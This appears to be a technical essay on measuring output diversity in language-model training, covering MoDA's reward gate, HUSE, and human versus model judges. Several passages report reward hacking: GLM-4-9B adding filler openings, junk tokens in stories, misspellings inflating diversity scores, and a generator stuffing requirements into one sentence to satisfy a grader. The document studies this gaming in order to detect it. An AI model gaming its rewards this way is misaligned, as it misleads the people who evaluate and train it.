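Many requests, such as for a poem, have no correct answer to check. A quality gate instead requires a minimum score from a reward model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses such a gate in a training method called MoDA. The title refers to the number of different shades its model named when asked 100 times for a shade of blue.

MoDA gives the model a different role number for each response, using a simple instruction such as "You are role 3". Without a number, the model should behave normally. During training, the model answers each prompt in six roles, and the reward for each response takes four steps to calculate.

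1. Before training, the original model answers the prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. These scores set the threshold:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + a\,(s_{\max} - s_{\text{mean}})$$

2. The new response gets a quality reward that rises with its score but levels off well above the threshold.

3. If the score reaches the threshold, the response also gets a diversity reward, which is half of 1 minus its similarity to the closest of the other five responses. A response below the threshold gets no diversity reward at all.

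4. The program subtracts penalties for excessive length, for answering in the wrong language, and for faulty formatting or mentioning the role number.

Because the diversity reward uses the closest response, two near-copies both earn almost nothing, however different the other four are. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt accounts for some prompts being harder to answer well. But the threshold can be so lenient that a response worse than the original model's average still earns the full diversity reward. For example, if the original answers scored between 2 and 7 with an average of 4, and *a* were 0.5, the threshold would be 3.5.

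The gate is essential because this reward gives diversity a weight of 100 and quality a weight of 1. The paper compares MoDA with versions that simply add the two rewards. For versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the table gives average accuracy on seven general tests and the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance |
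|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | – | 0.132 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with the gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With a weight of 10 and no gate, the model scored almost perfectly on diversity but answered only 5.7% of questions correctly in its roles. An embedding distance close to 1 means the answers had almost nothing in common, which is suspicious when they all respond to the same prompt. The damage hardly appeared when the model answered without a role, so testing only its normal behaviour would have missed it.

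Another method, DARLING, multiplies quality by diversity, so gibberish with zero quality gets no reward. But a mediocre response can still score higher than a good one by being more unusual, since 0.5 × 0.6 is more than 0.9 × 0.2. When *Forty Shades of Blue* trained DARLING on the same prompts as MoDA, its research paper proposals were the most varied of any method without thinking, with a distance of 0.541 compared with 0.155 for the original model. Their quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33. DARLING did better on other tasks, and the comparison was made by the developers of a rival method, so it may not show DARLING at its best.

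The next table applies the rules to different responses to a mathematics problem. The entries follow from the formulas and are not experimental results.

| Response | Bonus for every response | DIVER's bonus | MoDA's gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by an unusual method | Yes | Yes, up to the cap | Yes |
| Correct, with misspelled words | Yes, if the score compares strings | Yes, with the BLEU-based score | Probably little |
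| Correct, then an unrelated problem | Yes | Yes, up to the cap | Only if the reward model tolerates the addition |
| Wrong but unusual | Yes | No | Only if the reward model overrates it |
| Gibberish | Yes | No | Only if the reward model overrates it |

The gate moves much of the risk to the reward model. MoDA's reward model favoured long answers, and one model trained with it, GLM-4-9B, began its answers with needless openings such as "As a model...". Its quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied writing, fell from 4.14 before training to 2.70. In a separate check, removing the openings raised the score from 2.74 to 3.30, which suggests that they explain about two-fifths of the loss. The model was exploiting the reward model's quality score, and the length penalty was too weak to prevent it.

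Switching languages most closely resembles the typos of 2020. An embedding model trained mainly on English may place a translated answer far from the original, so a change of language can look like a change of meaning. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that without the penalty, language mixing sometimes lowered quality, but it gives no figures. GLM-4-9B mixed languages so often that it needed a much larger penalty than the other models.

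MoDA's results are also less reassuring when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In that setting, the embedding distance on open-ended prompts rose from 0.136 to 0.909, not far below the ungated versions in the table. The paper reports this figure alongside accuracy on the seven general tests, but the model took those tests without role numbers, so the accuracy scores do not cover the varied answers. NoveltyBench does rate varied answers, and its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with written reasoning but rose from 4.58 to 5.47 without it. The gate prevented the worst failures, but quality could still fall below its original level.

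### Non-English tokens without a diversity reward

A model can produce malformed tokens even when it was not rewarded for diversity. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a frozen copy of the same model to score them against a list of criteria. The reward was therefore the model's own quality score. The training led to stray non-English tokens in some stories. One story describes a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by a junk string where a reader would expect the name of a newspaper.

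Motwani and colleagues call this reward hacking. They print one example but do not report how many stories were affected, or whether removing the junk tokens would have lowered the score. The tokens may have raised the reward, or the judge may just not have penalised them.

The stories also became more repetitive as the stray tokens appeared. A score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 in the original model to 13.58, and the entropy of the model's token choices fell by about a quarter. A diversity score that counted the stray tokens as new words could have hidden part of this decline in variety.

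The solution Motwani and colleagues propose is a judge that compares two stories at a time instead of giving each a mark. It starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. Half the reward always depends on the newest criterion, so a trick that satisfies the older ones becomes less valuable. Repetition fell to 7.52, and entropy stayed at 93% of its starting level. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, chose the new stories over the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for stories from the model trained on marks.

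Changing the quality reward had already made the stories less repetitive. The researchers then added a diversity bonus, which rewarded stories whose internal representations in the model differed from those of the other stories. The preference rate on the same test dropped from 73.9% to 60.0%. On a second writing test it dropped from 69.3% to 48.9%, while the score on a third rose slightly, from 80.9 to 82.2.

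## What human checks catch, and whether model judges can replace them

Niu and Bansal hired people to rate their chatbots because the automatic scores could not show whether the replies had improved. A person can see that "insatll the driver" adds nothing new after "install the driver", but distinct-1 counts "insatll" as an extra word. The ratings were also not used in training, so the chatbots could not learn to fool the raters. This protection weakens if researchers keep revising a model until raters like it, because the raters' mistakes then influence which version the researchers keep.

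### Raters who see one text at a time

A person who reads a single reply can't tell whether the chatbot gives the same reply to everyone. In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of rating with fake product reviews. They collected 1,800 reviews from 12 text generators, most of them trained on Amazon reviews, and mixed these reviews with 1,800 real ones. Then 900 crowd workers each labeled 20 reviews as real or fake, so five people judged every review.

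The generators with the least varied output fooled the workers most often. A bland review that resembles thousands of others looks real on its own, and a worker who reads 20 reviews from many sources is unlikely to notice that one generator keeps producing similar ones. Classifiers trained on thousands of reviews from each generator caught the repetitive generators most easily. People who judge texts one at a time can therefore rate a repetitive model above a varied one.

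The study shows little about malformed words because Gârbacea and colleagues used a special marker for words outside the vocabulary, in both real and fake reviews, and told the workers that it did not indicate whether a review was fake. Some workers later explained their decisions, citing faults such as grammatical errors, wrong wording and repeated phrases. They also distrusted reviews that were too formal or lacked emotion.

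### Combining ratings with the model's own probabilities

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed a score called HUSE, which combines human ratings with information the raters don't have, the probability the model assigns to each sentence. Suppose a chatbot answers every message with "I don't know". Raters find each reply normal, but the model assigns it a probability close to 1 and assigns human replies a probability close to 0. Anyone who sees those probabilities can tell the two apart every time.

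HUSE describes each sentence *y*, written in response to a text *x*, by two numbers:

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)}{\text{length of } y} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{average typicality rating}$$

For the second number, 20 crowd workers rate how typical the sentence is. A program plots 100 human and 100 machine sentences as points, using the two numbers as coordinates, and guesses the origin of each sentence from its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice the share of wrong guesses. A score of 1 means that the program is wrong half the time, which is no better than chance, and 0 means that it is always right.

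Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best possible guesser needs to know only how probable a sentence is in the model's output and in human writing. Nobody knows the second probability, so they use the typicality ratings in its place. For sentences from Reddit, the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of each sentence's actual frequency.

Repeating the calculation with the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. If the model's probabilities make the guesses more accurate, the extra accuracy must come from a lack of variety, which gives a diversity score:

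$$\text{HUSE-D} = 1 + \text{HUSE} - \text{HUSE-Q}$$

The table shows what happened when Hashimoto and colleagues lowered the temperature of two models.

| Task | Temperature | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) | Both (HUSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

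HUSE falls on both tasks at the lower temperature because the models lose more variety than they gain in quality. Judged by the ratings alone, the lower temperature looks like a great improvement, because the sentences become hard to distinguish from human ones.

A chatbot that misspelled words for a higher diversity score should do badly on HUSE, since raters would find its replies atypical. The 2019 experiments did not test this. The models sometimes wrote a marker for an unknown word, and Hashimoto and colleagues told raters to treat it as a rare but appropriate word, so a misspelling outside the vocabulary would pass as one.

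HUSE is also expensive. Two hundred sentences with 20 ratings each require 4,000 ratings, although Hashimoto and colleagues found that 50 test examples were often enough. Calculating the score also requires the model's probabilities, which outsiders can't always obtain for commercial models. A low HUSE shows that a model's output differs from human writing, but a better guesser might still find a difference when the score is high.

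### Showing raters several texts together

A simpler remedy is to let raters compare texts side by side. In a study of story similarity, Thennal D K and Hatzel gave people three stories written for the same prompt and asked which of two was closer in plot to the third. Two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of the 100 groups.

In 28 groups, a model wrote the reference story, and raters chose between a story by a different model and one by a person. They picked the model's story 91% of the time. In 11 groups, a person wrote the reference story, and raters chose between another human story and a model's. They still picked the model's story 73% of the time, though 11 groups are too few to establish how common this is.

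The two raters agreed on 86% of the groups. Researchers often express agreement as kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For a choice between two equally common answers,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{share of agreement} - 0.5}{0.5}$$

so 86% corresponds to about 0.72. In the study of fake reviews, kappa was only 0.27. The texts and raters differed too, but people seem to find it easier to agree on which stories are alike than on whether a single review is fake. Agreement on the stories fell to between 73% and 76% when the two candidates came from different models and neither had written the reference story.

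### Errors, missing details and borrowed answers

Individual workers in the review study were right 67% of the time. They recognised 79% of the real reviews but only 54% of the fake ones, which is close to chance. Taking the majority vote of five workers raised accuracy to 88% on real reviews but only to 57% on fake ones. Adding raters cancels out random mistakes but doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a tendency to believe that a review is real.

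Other researchers often can't repeat a human evaluation. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 5% of human evaluations can be repeated from public information. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) attributes this partly to past reporting standards, but adds that text quality is itself hard to quantify.

Papers still report their human evaluations poorly. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers that used people to evaluate longer machine-written texts. Only about half included the guidelines for raters, and very few included a power analysis, which calculates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Gârbacea and colleagues did include one, calculating that they needed at least 111 reviews per generator, and they used 150.

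The share of papers that include human evaluation is also falling. Mei and colleagues used language models to sort 9,172 conference papers. By their counts, 61% of the papers on generating longer texts included a human evaluation in 2023 and 66% did in 2024, but only 43% did in 2025. The number of human evaluations still rose in 2025, because the number of papers on generating longer texts more than doubled from 2024.

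Some of the people who do this work now use language models themselves. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers that came from language models. Their most common clues were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work, and 14 of them had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite earlier estimates that roughly a third of crowd workers use language models for writing tasks. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI for parts of the survey.

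These figures concern written answers, and nobody in the survey estimated how many workers use a model to choose a rating. This use may be harder to spot, because a rating contains no prose that could reveal it. If workers copy a chatbot's verdicts, a study's "human" ratings come from an unknown model that the researchers cannot check. Researchers try to prevent this by warning workers or disabling copy and paste, but workers can get around both, and Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning may give some workers the idea of using a chatbot.

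### What model judges save, and how well they agree with people

Using a model judge openly at least lets researchers choose the model and publish its instructions. It is also far cheaper than using human judges. Thennal D K and Hatzel paid people $1.30 per judgement, and each judgement took an estimated four minutes. Their full comparison of ten models and human writers had 53,240 groups of stories. Having a person judge each group once would have cost about $69,000 and taken more than 3,500 hours, so they used an automatic method instead.

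They first tested three automatic methods on the 100 groups that people had judged. GPT-5, as a judge, agreed with the human judgements 81% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 86% of the time. They also asked GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5, but its agreement was close to chance when it gave a 2 or 3. Researchers could therefore use the model for the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people.

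The commonsense study by Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whole sets of sentences, and five trained raters agreed with its choices 80.6% of the time on average. The raters' kappa with one another was 0.45, which corresponds to about 72.5% agreement if the two answers were equally common. The raters seem to have agreed with the model more often than with each other, which can happen if the model's choices are close to the majority view.

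This result depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second set in 87% of cases, even after they shuffled the order. They solved the problem by asking it to score each set separately from 1 to 5, five times, and comparing the average scores.

Chen and colleagues checked their model judge on only 18 prompts. For each prompt, people compared four responses from the model trained with DQO, their diversity method, with four from the model trained on quality alone. They gave a preference between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 meaning that the DQO responses were more diverse. People favoured DQO on 17 prompts and were undecided on one. The model judge favoured it on 16, so the two broadly agreed that DQO produced more variety.

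Chen and colleagues call the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation between the published figures is only 0.41. With 18 prompts, the 95% range runs from about −0.07 to 0.74, so the true correlation could be zero. On one prompt, the model judge gave DQO 0.80 while people gave it 0.51. A judge that always favoured DQO, regardless of the text, would have matched people's preference on 17 of the 18 prompts. The comparison supports the overall preference for DQO but is weak evidence that the model judge can identify which individual sets are varied.

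The same difference appears in research on stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that model ratings correlate highly with human ratings when used to rank story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately on individual stories. Averaging over many stories removes much of the random error. However, a model judge that supplies the reward in training has to score individual texts, where it agrees with people less.

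### Agreement that comes from shortcuts

An automatic evaluator can also match human ratings for the wrong reason. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared trained evaluators with measures that are too simple to judge quality. For chatbots, these were the length of a reply and its perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts it), neither of which takes account of the message being answered. Yet on one of three collections of conversations, the two combined matched human ratings better than any trained evaluator did. On the other two, a simple measure came close to the best trained evaluator.

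For news summaries, the simple measure was density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article. Density tends to go with accuracy because copied sentences are usually true to the source. Durmus and colleagues tested how often each method agreed with people about which of two summarisers was more accurate. They then repeated the test on the summarisers that produced accurate summaries with little copying.

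| Method | All pairs of summarisers | Pairs of accurate summarisers that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC, a trained evaluator | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE, a trained evaluator | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Evaluator trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Across all pairs, density appears as useful as the trained evaluators. Among the accurate summarisers that copy little, density no longer helps, and both ready-made evaluators do worse than chance. DAE's scores correlated at 0.76 with density but only 0.38 with human ratings. Durmus and colleagues trained their own evaluator so that its internal representation would not reveal density, and it did best in both columns.

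These evaluators are much smaller than the language models that now act as judges, so the percentages may not carry over, but the test is still worth copying. If a model judge prefers the more diverse chatbot 80% of the time, researchers should check how often the one with longer replies would have won, and whether the judge still agrees with people when replies are equally long. In the DQO study, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for lists and varied formatting in some of its explanations, which may be another shortcut to test.

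A model judge becomes less trustworthy once a generator is trained to maximize its score. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a generator that learned to write scientific abstracts to match a list of eight requirements, such as the research area and the animal studied. An automatic grader checked each requirement separately. The generator learned to write one short sentence that mentioned all eight, and the grader gave it 8 out of 8. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good reference answers.

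None of the comparisons between model and human judgments of diversity deliberately included misspelled replies. Researchers can easily test a judge on them by misspelling a few words in a set of identical replies and checking whether the judge rates the set as more varied. If so, the judge has the same weakness as distinct-1.

### A practical check

Suppose a team trains a support chatbot with a diversity reward. Across 1,000 ten-word replies, the number of different words rises from 800 to 1,000, so distinct-1 rises from 0.080 to 0.100. The following check would show how much of the gain is real.

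1. **Read the replies that gained most.** A program can list the words that only the new chatbot uses and sort the replies by how many of them they contain. A person should read those at the top, because nobody knows in advance what the chatbot has learned to do. A spell-checker would find typos but would miss an unrelated problem added after a correct answer.

2. **Mark the malformed tokens in both chatbots' replies.** The person marking them should not know which chatbot wrote which reply. A spell-checker can produce the shortlist, and a language model can suggest what each word was meant to be. Someone who knows the subject still has to separate "insatll" from "fdisk", and to read some replies in full for errors such as "form" in place of "from".

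3. **Correct the malformed tokens and recalculate the score.** A program can do all of this. Say the old replies contain 20 different malformed words and the new ones 150, and that the correct spellings all occur elsewhere in the same replies. The counts fall to 780 and 850, and distinct-1 to 0.078 and 0.085. The gain shrinks from 0.020 to 0.007, so 65% of it came from malformed words.

4. **Have people compare quality.** They should see the old and new replies to the same message in random order, without knowing which is which. If the chatbots are equally good, 100 comparisons without ties will usually give a result between 40–60 and 60–40, so a win by 55 to 45 proves little. With 400 comparisons, the range narrows to about 45–55%. A model judge can extend the comparison to thousands of replies if it agrees with people on a sample and played no part in the training.

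5. **Have people judge variety on whole sets.** Unlike Tevet and Berant's instructions to ignore quality, these should state that misspellings and irrelevant additions do not count as variety. A model judge can take over most of this work too, provided that it passes the test with planted misspellings.

Larger sets in the last step are more likely to contain repeated replies. If a chatbot gives the same stock reply to one message in ten, the chance that a random set contains it at least twice is 8% with five replies and 61% with 20. Larger sets are also tiring for people to read, which is a good reason to use a model judge or a program that looks for near-copies, and to have people confirm what it finds.

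### How many replies to read

The replies that gained most are useful for finding an exploit, but they can't show how common it is. That requires a random sample. If a share *p* of all replies contain a typo, the chance of finding none in *n* random replies is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The largest rate that a clean sample leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

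For 100 replies, that is about 3%. Finding 100 clean replies would not rule out that a chatbot makes a typo in 3% of its replies, which would be 30,000 faulty replies in every million. The last column of the table assumes the reader overlooks half of the faulty replies.

| Random replies read, no typos found | Highest likely rate if the reader misses nothing | If the reader misses half |
|---|---|---|
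| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A spell-checker is most valuable here, because it can go through every reply and leave only the unknown words for a person.

Whether 100 replies are enough depends on the size of the gain. In the invented example, if 3% of the 1,000 replies had typos and each faulty reply added one different word, typos would add about 30 words. That is 15% of the 200-word gain, so 100 clean replies would be enough to show that typos were not the main cause.

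A reader would need a larger sample to check Niu and Bansal's results. Distinct-1 was 0.0074 for their ordinary chatbot and 0.0082 for MinAvgOut. One new misspelling in every 1,250 words would account for the whole difference. If replies averaged ten words, 0.8% of them would contain a typo, and a reader would have to find no typos in about 375 replies to rule this out.
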